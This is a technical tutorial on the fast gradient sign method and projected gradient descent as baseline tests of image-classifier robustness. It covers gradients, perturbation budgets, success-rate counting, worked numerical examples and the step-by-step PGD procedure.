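# The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as baseline tests of neural network robustness

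## What an adversarial robustness test measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. An adversarial robustness test attacks a model with such changes, up to a stated size, and counts how many inputs the model still classifies correctly. The usual first tests for neural networks are two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, which changes the input in a single step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied PGD, which takes many smaller steps.

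Some people run these tests because they expect real attackers, such as spammers or malware writers trying to evade a filter. Others want to know how a model behaves in the worst case, which an attack searches for directly and random testing rarely reaches. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

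Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the phenomenon to wide notice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss (its error score) for the wrong label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, and repeated the search with different weights to find the one that gave the smallest successful change. Each adversarial example therefore required a series of optimisations, far more computation than FGSM's single step. The search succeeded on every image they tried. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard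 deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Other networks also misclassified many of the adversarial examples.

### Logits, loss and the input gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers called features, such as the pixel values of an image, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

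The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. It finds which way to adjust them by backpropagation, which works back from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how fast the loss changes with each weight.

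A gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute the input gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each input feature. This takes roughly one forward and one backward pass. For example, consider a model with two classes and three features, in which the true class leads the other by a logit difference of 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on some input, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −(1 − 0.8) times the coefficients (2, −1, 0.5), or (−0.4, 0.2, −0.1). Lowering the first feature by 0.01 therefore raises the loss by about 0.004, and raising the second by the same amount adds about 0.002. In a deep network, these rates change as the input changes, so the gradient is accurate only near the current input.

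### The attack as a bounded search

Write x for the input, y for its true label, δ for the change and L for the loss. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, keeping every feature of x + δ in its valid range.

ε is the perturbation budget, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change by some stated measure, or norm. Mądry and colleagues call the maximisation over δ the inner maximisation because in adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated during the process) it is nested inside the ordinary minimisation over the weights.

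The attacker wants a wrong answer but increases the loss instead, because the loss changes smoothly and has a gradient to follow. Whether the answer is right changes only at the boundary between classes, so it gives no such gradient. Loss and correctness are closely related but not the same. A cross-entropy loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the answer is right. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) means that the answer is wrong. Between those values the answer can be right or wrong, so a test has to check the predicted label itself.

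Most tests use one of two norms to measure the change to the input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For a change of (0.03, −0.04, 0) to three features, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.04 and the ℓ2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. Changing all three features by 0.04 keeps the ℓ∞ norm at 0.04 but raises the ℓ2 norm to about 0.069.

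The gap becomes very large when there are many features. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features per image. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every feature by up to that amount, for an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rules out a change of that length, but it allows a change of 0.5 to one pixel value, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness figure for one cannot be used as a figure for the other.

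### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. The choice of attack can greatly change the measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy, the network's accuracy was 64.2%. When they computed it on a copy trained only on unaltered images, accuracy was 86.0%, so that test alone would have made the network seem almost unaffected.

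Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, report an even steeper drop for LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks. Its success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was a model with a defence published in 2020. They also found that defences built to withstand strong white-box attacks held up well against attackers without access to the model. But a defence that withstands such attackers may still fail against a white-box attack, as Carlini and colleagues stress, so a baseline test should be white-box. Transfer attacks remain useful as a cross-check, especially when a model's gradients are a misleading guide for the attack, a problem known as gradient masking.

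Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label y and accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen label t. For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as benign. Untargeted attacks should in theory be easier, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but a targeted search can be more effective in practice. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, 40 steps of untargeted PGD left 93.2% accuracy, and 40 steps of targeted PGD left 92.7%. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of attack on images at several resolutions. They found that targeted attacks needed only modestly larger changes, and that the gap narrowed as resolution rose.

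### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. An attack can only estimate this share, because it tries a limited number of changes to each input. The tester counts the inputs on which none of those changes caused an error. When an attack succeeds, anyone can verify that the changed input stays within the budget and that the model misclassifies it. When an attack fails, the input may still have an adversarial example that the search missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always at or above the true figure, and a stronger attack gives a closer estimate.

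The true robust accuracy of most networks is too hard to compute. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. But exact answers can be found for small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) studied networks whose units either pass a value on or output zero. They used a yes-or-no variable for the state of each unit that was not already determined, and a solver then either found an adversarial example or proved that there was none. One MNIST network took about ten hours on eight processors. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, PGD caused errors on 4.11% of test images, and the true error rate was 4.38%. For a network of the same design, trained and tested at a budget of 0.4, PGD caused errors on 39.22%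 and the true rate was 48.98%, so a PGD test would have put its robust accuracy at about 61% when it was 51%.

How much PGD underestimates the error rate depends on the model as well as the perturbation budget. On another MNIST network, again with a budget of 0.1, PGD found errors on 11.51% of images, while the solver found them on at least 14.36%. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the allowed region, so a small measured drop in accuracy is weak evidence of robustness when many inputs are like this.

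Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, give another example of this. They ran attacks with a limit on the total change to an image, then added a cap on the change to each pixel value. The cap only rules out some of the allowed changes, so it cannot make the true worst case worse. Yet against one model for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a cap of 4/255 raised the attack's success rate from 63.50% to 67.25%. The search had worked better in the smaller space, so the first figure had understated the same model's weakness.

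Certification methods prove that some inputs have no adversarial example within the budget. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. The lower bound is often very loose if the model was not trained with certification in mind.

### Counting successes

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and they do not all count the same inputs. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy before the attack and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD, which gives three different success rates depending on which inputs are counted. The rates in the table are calculated on the assumption that the attack turned no wrong answer into a right one.

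| What counts as a success | Out of | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer became wrong | Inputs classified correctly before the attack | 41.5 / 87.3 = 47.5% |
| The answer after the attack is wrong | All inputs | 100 − 45.8 = 54.2% |
| The answer changed | All inputs | Between 41.5% and 54.2% |

The last rate is a range because it depends on how many wrong answers the attack changed into different wrong answers. Djilani and colleagues define success this way, and point out that the rate equals one minus robust accuracy for a model with 100% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs). *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that also take in video and text, counts only inputs that the model first got right, so that its ordinary mistakes do not inflate the rate. *SoK* (2024) similarly criticizes success rates over all inputs because they make attacks look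 more effective on models that were already performing badly.

An attack success rate that leaves out a model's initial mistakes can mislead when comparing two models. Suppose model A has 95% clean accuracy and 57% robust accuracy, and model B has 60% and 42%. The attack succeeds on 40% of the inputs that A first got right and on 30% of those that B first got right. B looks more robust by success rate, although A classifies more inputs correctly under attack. Reporting both clean and robust accuracy over the same full test set avoids this problem, and readers can calculate the other rates from them.

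### Choosing the budget

The budget rests on the assumption that no allowed change alters the true label. If an attack could turn a cat into a recognisable dog, the model would be right to answer "dog", but the test would mark it wrong. The data format provides a lower reference point for the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel value, so differences smaller than 1/255 of the range are lost when the image is stored, and a classifier has no good reason to react to them.

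Standard budgets are well above that. For CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which Mądry and colleagues write as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For MNIST, they used 0.3. This larger budget is defensible because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits after large changes. Croce and colleagues also use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, with 4/255 for ImageNet and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A budget that suits one dataset may not suit another. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, kept 8/255 for most of its datasets but used 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue because larger changes might alter the images' true labels.

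Even on CIFAR-10 the assumption holds only roughly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that had been attacked at 8/255. In this small study, about 10% of the images no longer fitted their original label, and people classified about 90% correctly. The best model in the paper reached 74% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and that score should be compared with a ceiling nearer 90% than 100%. People can also often see the changes. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a human trial in which people identified over 80% of the images perturbed at 8/255 as altered. This matters if a person will be watching the inputs, but much less if the test is about the model's worst case.

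A very large budget can be used to check the test itself. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, each is within 0.5 of mid-grey. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget above 0.5 can therefore turn every image into the same uniform grey square. The model must then give the same answer for every image, and with ten equally common classes that answer is right 10% of the time. They raised the point against an earlier paper by Uri Shaham and colleagues, which had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing with FGSM alone. Worst-case accuracy cannot be that high at this budget, so FGSM must have missed adversarial examples.

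## Running the one-step test: FGSM

FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation around the input, then moves to the allowed point where that approximation is highest. It needs only one input gradient, so it takes very little compute.

### Deriving the step

Write g for the input gradient and gᵢ for its entry for feature i. For a small change δ to an input with n features:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

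The attacker cannot alter L(x, y), so the task is to make the sum of the other terms as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever happens to the other features. The best choice is therefore +ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. Together, these choices are the FGSM step:

δ = ε · sign(g)

Each feature then adds ε|gᵢ| to the sum, so the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. For the gradient (−0.4, 0.2, −0.1) from the three-feature example in the previous section, a budget of 0.01 gives a step of (−0.01, 0.01, −0.01) and a predicted rise of 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007.

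The features share an ℓ2 budget, so moving one further leaves less for the others. The best step then points along the gradient, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂. For the same gradient and a budget of 0.01, the step is about (−0.0087, 0.0044, −0.0022) and the predicted rise is 0.0046. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give the general rule that the predicted rise is ε times the dual norm of g, where the dual is taken of the norm that limits the change. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

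For a targeted attack, the tester computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen label t and steps downhill: δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)). Goodfellow and colleagues used a similar single step to turn random noise into images that a CIFAR-10 network would assign to a chosen class. The step succeeded in 75.3% of attempts on average, but in only 24.7% when the target was the aeroplane class. They warned that the success rate might be lower on datasets with more classes, because a step towards one class can also raise the score of another.

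The result may fall outside the valid range, such as a pixel value above 1, so the last operation clips each feature back into range. The clipped step is still the best solution to the approximate problem under an ℓ∞ budget, because each feature has moved as far as it can in the right direction. But under an ℓ2 budget, clipping leaves some of the budget unused when other features could have used it.

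### A worked example

Logistic regression separates two classes using a single score, the weighted sum of the features. It gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^−score) and predicts that class when the score is above zero. Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0.5, −0.1), the input is (0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5), there is no bias term, and the true class is positive. The score is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the model gives the true class a probability of 0.634 and classifies the input correctly.

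The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −(1 − 0.634) times the weights. The table shows how an FGSM step with ε = 0.2 changes each feature.

| Feature | Weight | Input | Input gradient | Change | New input | Contribution to the fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.73 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.37 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.18 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
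| 4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | +0.2 | 0.7 | 0.02 |

The score falls by 0.72, from 0.55 to −0.17, and the model now gives the wrong answer. Each of the four features changes by 0.2, but the first contributes twenty times as much to the fall as the fourth, so the size of a feature's change does not indicate the feature's importance.

No other change within the budget could have lowered the score further. The score is a weighted sum, so changing a feature by a given amount has the same effect on it wherever the input is, and the loss always rises as the score falls. FGSM therefore finds the true worst case for logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. The smallest budget that brings this input to the boundary is 0.55 divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 3.6, or about 0.153.

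Even here, the predicted rise in the loss is 0.26, less than the actual rise of 0.33 (from 0.46 to 0.78), because cross-entropy curves upwards as the score falls. But the curve does not affect which change is worst.

A linear model with three or more classes can lose the guarantee, because the worst change for one rival class may not be the worst for another. The tester can restore it by taking a separate step against each rival, using the difference between the rival's weights and the true class's weights. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes. If the gradient for some feature changes sign halfway through the step, the second half of that feature's movement lowers the loss. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it cannot correct for this.

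### Setting up and paying for the test

An FGSM test on a trained network takes five operations:

1. Put the model in evaluation mode, since batch normalisation (layers that rescale values inside the network) can affect FGSM scores.
2. Run a forward pass and compute the cross-entropy loss for the true label.
3. Run a backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the input features.
4. Add ε times the sign of the gradient and clip the result to the valid range.
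5. Run the model on the changed inputs and count the right answers over the full test set.

Leaving out the sign is an easy mistake. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), which describes a widely known software library of attacks, gives a formula for FGSM that adds ε times the gradient itself. In the worked example, that version lowers the score only from 0.55 to about 0.17, and the attack fails. When the model classifies an input with near-certainty, the gradient is close to zero, so this version barely changes the input. With the sign in place, the scale of the gradient has no effect, so the code can either sum or average the loss over a batch.

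Papernot and colleagues also recommend reporting the library version, the attack and all its settings along with the accuracy. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether high accuracy comes from a robust model or a weak implementation of the attack.

Making the adversarial example takes one forward and one backward pass, and checking the model's prediction on it takes another forward pass. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) counts up to 9,727 passes per image for AutoAttack at its default settings. The gradient at the original input does not depend on ε, so a tester who wants results at forty values of ε can compute it once and then run one forward pass per value.

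### The original results

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on networks that had not been trained to resist it. These included a shallow softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum per class and has no hidden layers, and a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
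|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 budget applies to images that preprocessing had put on a different scale, so it is not comparable with the 8/255 budget used in later tests.

Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks gave little protection against FGSM. An attack on the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of MNIST images. Training on FGSM examples cut a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, although such a gain can come from misleading gradients rather than robustness.

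These results showed that a single step, which takes little compute, could make ordinary networks misclassify inputs. They can't be used to estimate how a current model would do, because the networks and training methods are long out of date.

### Why tiny changes can add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear models, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as researchers had suspected. In a linear model with n features and an average absolute weight of m, an FGSM step changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn. The change grows with n even though the ℓ∞ size of the step stays at ε.

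In a linear model of CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 features, weights averaging 0.05 in absolute size and a budget of 8/255, FGSM changes the score by only about 0.0016 per feature on average, but by about 4.8 in total. With random signs instead of the gradient's, most of these changes would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.09 if the weights were equal in size. This is why networks can withstand heavy random noise and still fail on a much smaller change in a well-chosen direction.

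The argument carries over to deep networks because designers make them fairly linear to make them easier to train. It also predicts that adversarial examples should fill broad regions, since any step aligned well enough with the gradient should produce one. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST image along the FGSM direction and plotted the logits against ε. The logits followed nearly straight segments, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε.

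"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposes that one model's adversarial examples fool another because different models trained on the same task learn similar weights. When a maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that responds strongly only near particular stored points, did so 54.3% of the time. Under FGSM, the radial basis function network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST images, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

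#### Does the effect really grow with the number of features?

Tanay and Griffin (*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, 2016) object that the model's original score also grows with the number of features. If the score and the attack's effect on it grow at the same rate, the attack gains nothing from extra features. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first on the usual 28 × 28 images and then on versions enlarged to 200 × 200, which have over fifty times as many pixels. Making the classifier fail on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

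They also built a problem in which a linear model has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and people would then be unsure of the class too. On this account, linearity leads to adversarial examples only if the boundary is also tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary, so that it passes close to the data.

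Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead correct for the size of the weights. Networks usually start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the values inside the network at a steady scale. The effect of the attack then grows with √n instead of n, so an image with four times as many pixels is about twice as vulnerable. They prove this for untrained networks of most common feedforward designs. In their experiments, the growth persisted after ordinary training and after training on PGD examples, but it faded when they more strongly discouraged the network from reacting to small changes in the input.

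The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they study different models. With random starting weights, the terms of the original score mostly cancel, so the score stays about the same size as the image gets larger, while the attack's effect grows. The weights that Tanay and Griffin trained resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, so the score also grows with image size. High dimension can therefore make a model more vulnerable, but how much depends on what the model has learned.

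#### Is the network linear between an image and its adversarial example?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. They studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear until one of its units switches on or off. Their algorithm finds, layer by layer, every point along a straight line through the input space where a unit switches. These points divide the line into pieces, and the network follows a different linear formula on each.

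The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many pieces, whereas the linear explanation, taken literally, implies that both lie on the same piece. For ordinarily trained networks, the line crossed 1.36 times as many pieces on MNIST and 1.78 times as many on CIFAR-10, at the median, as a line of the same length in a random direction.

Crossing many pieces matters little if their formulas are nearly the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image, which FGSM uses, with the gradients on the pieces along the way. The average error was above 250%, so the straight-line approximation was poor for these networks over the distance that FGSM travels.

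#### What survives of the explanation

FGSM can still work under these conditions because the rise in the loss depends on the average gradient along the whole step. The loss goes up as long as that average agrees on balance with the chosen signs, even if the gradient's individual values change a great deal. This helps reconcile the 250% error with an experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found that the straight-line prediction closely matched the average damage from attacks.

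The approximation also seems to hold better for networks trained to resist attacks. Melamed and colleagues measured the gradient along the path from an image towards an adversarial example, using robust models for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The gradient changed little from one small step to the next, but the changes accumulated in the adversarial direction. In their examples, a linear approximation at the starting point followed the true logits closely. The model behaved less linearly on an image that was hard to attack, so FGSM may be least reliable on such images, which are the ones a tester most needs to check.

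More recent measurements support the claim about broad regions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for up to fifty mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close to a CIFAR-10 image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and it usually stayed short in the directions between them too. Adversarial examples are therefore not rare, isolated points. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between ordinary test images, and adversarial training made it flatter, which fits the contrast between ordinary and robust networks.

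*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step works in the simple case of two-layer networks with random weights. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends such results to more kinds of network. Neither result covers trained networks in general, and some trained networks resist a single step.

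The linear explanation gives a good reason why one step so often succeeds, but it does not fully explain why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism. They propose that networks pack more concepts into their internal values than those values can keep separate, so a change to one concept disturbs others. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to the very high dimension of the set of inputs that a network treats as one concept.

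### What FGSM is used for now

In 2026, researchers mostly run FGSM as a quick first test alongside a stronger attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) pairs it with PGD and random noise on image classifiers. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) runs it at three perturbation budgets, starting at 1% of the feature range, on models that detect attacks in network traffic. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recommends it for teaching and simple benchmarks because it is easy to interpret and takes little compute.

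FGSM also suits robustness curves, which plot accuracy against the budget. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) draws such curves for MNIST with both FGSM and PGD, at budgets from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01. A curve shows where accuracy starts to fall, which a test at a single budget can miss.

Some evaluations give FGSM more weight than a quick check should have. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asked AI agents to audit medical prediction models using a security score out of 100, with FGSM counting for 35%. The FGSM part is 1 minus the fall in AUROC, where AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a breast cancer dataset, logistic regression scored 0.004 on this part, while an ensemble of decision trees trained on FGSM examples scored a perfect 1.

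Decision trees have no useful gradient, so the audit uses a transfer attack, computing the step on a separate logistic regression and testing the result on the trees. Eniolade notes that the perfect score could mean either that the trees resist the attack or that the substitute model's gradient gave useless directions, and that the audit cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because the model's total of 90.41 would have fallen below 80, the cut-off for the top rating, if its FGSM component had been below about 0.70.

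FGSM can also expose a badly configured PGD test. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for cybersecurity data, PGD with small steps did less damage than FGSM on both datasets and overtook it only when the step size reached 0.05. A well-configured PGD attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM at the same budget, so a tester who sees less should check the PGD settings before trusting either result.

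## Running the iterative test: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes a new gradient before each of its small steps, so unlike FGSM it can change direction along the way. If a step takes the change to the input outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point, which is the "projection" in the name. The word "descent" comes from ordinary optimisation, which usually aims to make something smaller, but the attack increases the loss, as *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) points out.

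### The algorithm line by line

The tester chooses an ℓ∞ budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps and a number of restarts. The procedure for an input x with true label y is then:

1. Run the model on the unaltered input. If the answer is wrong, count an error and go on to the next input.
2. Draw a random change δ, with each feature's value uniform between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to the valid range.
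3. Compute the gradient g of the loss for label y at the current point, x + δ.
4. Add α · sign(g) to δ.
5. Project δ onto the budget by resetting any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε.
6. Clip x + δ to the valid range and run the model on it. If the answer is wrong, count an error and go on to the next input.
7. Repeat lines 3 to 6 for the chosen number of steps.
8. Go back to line 2 for a new random start, until the restarts run out.

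An input counts as correctly classified if the attack fails on every restart. For a targeted attack, line 3 uses the chosen label t and line 4 subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The gradient in line 3 has to be computed at the current point. Mądry and colleagues' update formula computes it at the original input x, apparently because of a slip in the notation. Code that follows the formula literally gets the same gradient signs at every step, so given enough steps it ends at the same point as FGSM. This test takes as much computation as PGD but is little stronger than a single step.

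The tester has to combine restarts separately for each input, counting the model as wrong if any restart causes an error. Suppose two runs each leave 8 of 10 inputs correctly classified. If the runs caused errors on different inputs, the model failed on four inputs and its robust accuracy is 60%. Averaging the two runs would give 80%.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a typical recent configuration with uniform random starts, 20 steps of 0.25ε and three restarts, and kept the worst result for each image. The images were small greyscale pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. A network with ordinary training correctly classified 91.6% of the unaltered test images, but none of the 10,000 images attacked at a budget of 0.1.

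PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts computes 2,000 gradients for an input that survives, while FGSM computes one. Stopping at the first error, as in line 6, avoids most of this computation on a weak model. A tester who also wants to know how high the loss can go has to let every run finish.

### Projecting onto the budget

*Projection* here means finding the allowed change that is closest to the current one in Euclidean distance, as *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) defines it. The square of that distance is a sum with one term per feature. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the limit on each feature is the same whatever the others do, so each term can be minimised separately. A feature within its limit stays where it is, and a feature beyond it moves to the nearer end:

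δᵢ ← max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ))

Under an ℓ2 budget, the features share a single limit. The nearest allowed change then points in the same direction and is just short enough to fit:

δ ← ε · δ / max(ε, ‖δ‖₂)

The maximum in the denominator leaves δ unchanged if it is within the budget. For a change of (0.3, −0.6, 0.2) and a budget of 0.5, the ℓ∞ projection gives (0.3, −0.5, 0.2), altering only the second feature. The ℓ2 length of the change is 0.7, so the ℓ2 projection multiplies all three entries by 0.5/0.7 and gives about (0.21, −0.43, 0.14).

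The step, like the projection, depends on the norm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives both versions and uses α · g/‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget, so α is the length of the step. The random start must also fit the norm, for instance by using a random direction and a length of at most ε.

Clipping to the valid range is simple with an ℓ∞ budget, because both limits apply to each feature separately and combine into one range. With a budget of 8, a pixel whose original value is 250 on a scale from 0 to 255 can take any value from 242 to 255. With an ℓ2 budget, clipping after the projection can only bring features closer to their original values, so the change stays within the budget. However, the result may not be the point closest to the input before projection that satisfies both limits.

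### A one-feature example

Suppose an input has a single feature, the budget is 1, and a change of δ raises the loss by

L(δ) = δ − 1.25δ²

The model makes an error whenever the loss rises by more than 0.15, which happens for every δ between 0.2 and 0.6. The slope of the loss is 1 − 2.5δ, which is positive at the original input, zero at the peak (δ = 0.4), and negative beyond it.

The slope at the original input is positive, so FGSM moves the full distance to δ = 1. The loss there is lower than at the start, so the attack fails, even though a fifth of the allowed values of δ would have caused an error. The table compares this with PGD started from δ = 0 with a step size of 0.25.

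| Point | δ | Rise in loss | Slope | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | −0.25 | −1.5 | No |
| PGD, step 1 | 0.25 | 0.172 | 0.375 | Yes |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.5 | 0.188 | −0.25 | Yes |
| PGD, step 3 | 0.25 | 0.172 | 0.375 | Yes |
| True peak | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | Yes |

PGD succeeds at its first step, which reaches 0.25. The slope there is positive, so the second step goes to 0.5, past the peak at 0.4. The slope at 0.5 is negative, so the third step returns to 0.25. PGD then alternates between these two points and never reaches the peak, because a signed step always has the same length.

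Missing the peak does no harm here, but it would if the model were slightly more robust. If an error required a rise of more than 0.19, only values of δ between about 0.31 and 0.49 would cause one. PGD would keep jumping over that range no matter how many steps it took. Random restarts would help because a different start shifts all the points that PGD visits, and about 72% of starts lead to a point inside the range. Three random starts would all miss it only about 2% of the time.

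The example also shows why line 6 checks the model at every step. With the original threshold of 0.15 and a random start at −0.32, PGD moves to −0.07, 0.18 and 0.43, then alternates between 0.18 and 0.43. The model is wrong at 0.43, but after 20 steps the attack is at 0.18, where the model is right, so a test that checks only the final point would record a failed attack.

PGD with a fixed step size is not guaranteed to converge, even on convex problems. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) notes this and introduces a version that halves the step size when progress stalls.

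### From the basic iterative method to PGD

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended FGSM by applying it repeatedly with a small step and clipping after each one. Its basic iterative method starts from the unaltered image and has no restarts. The paper used pixel values from 0 to 255, changed each value by 1 per step, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. With ε = 8, this gives 10 steps, two more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the allowed region.

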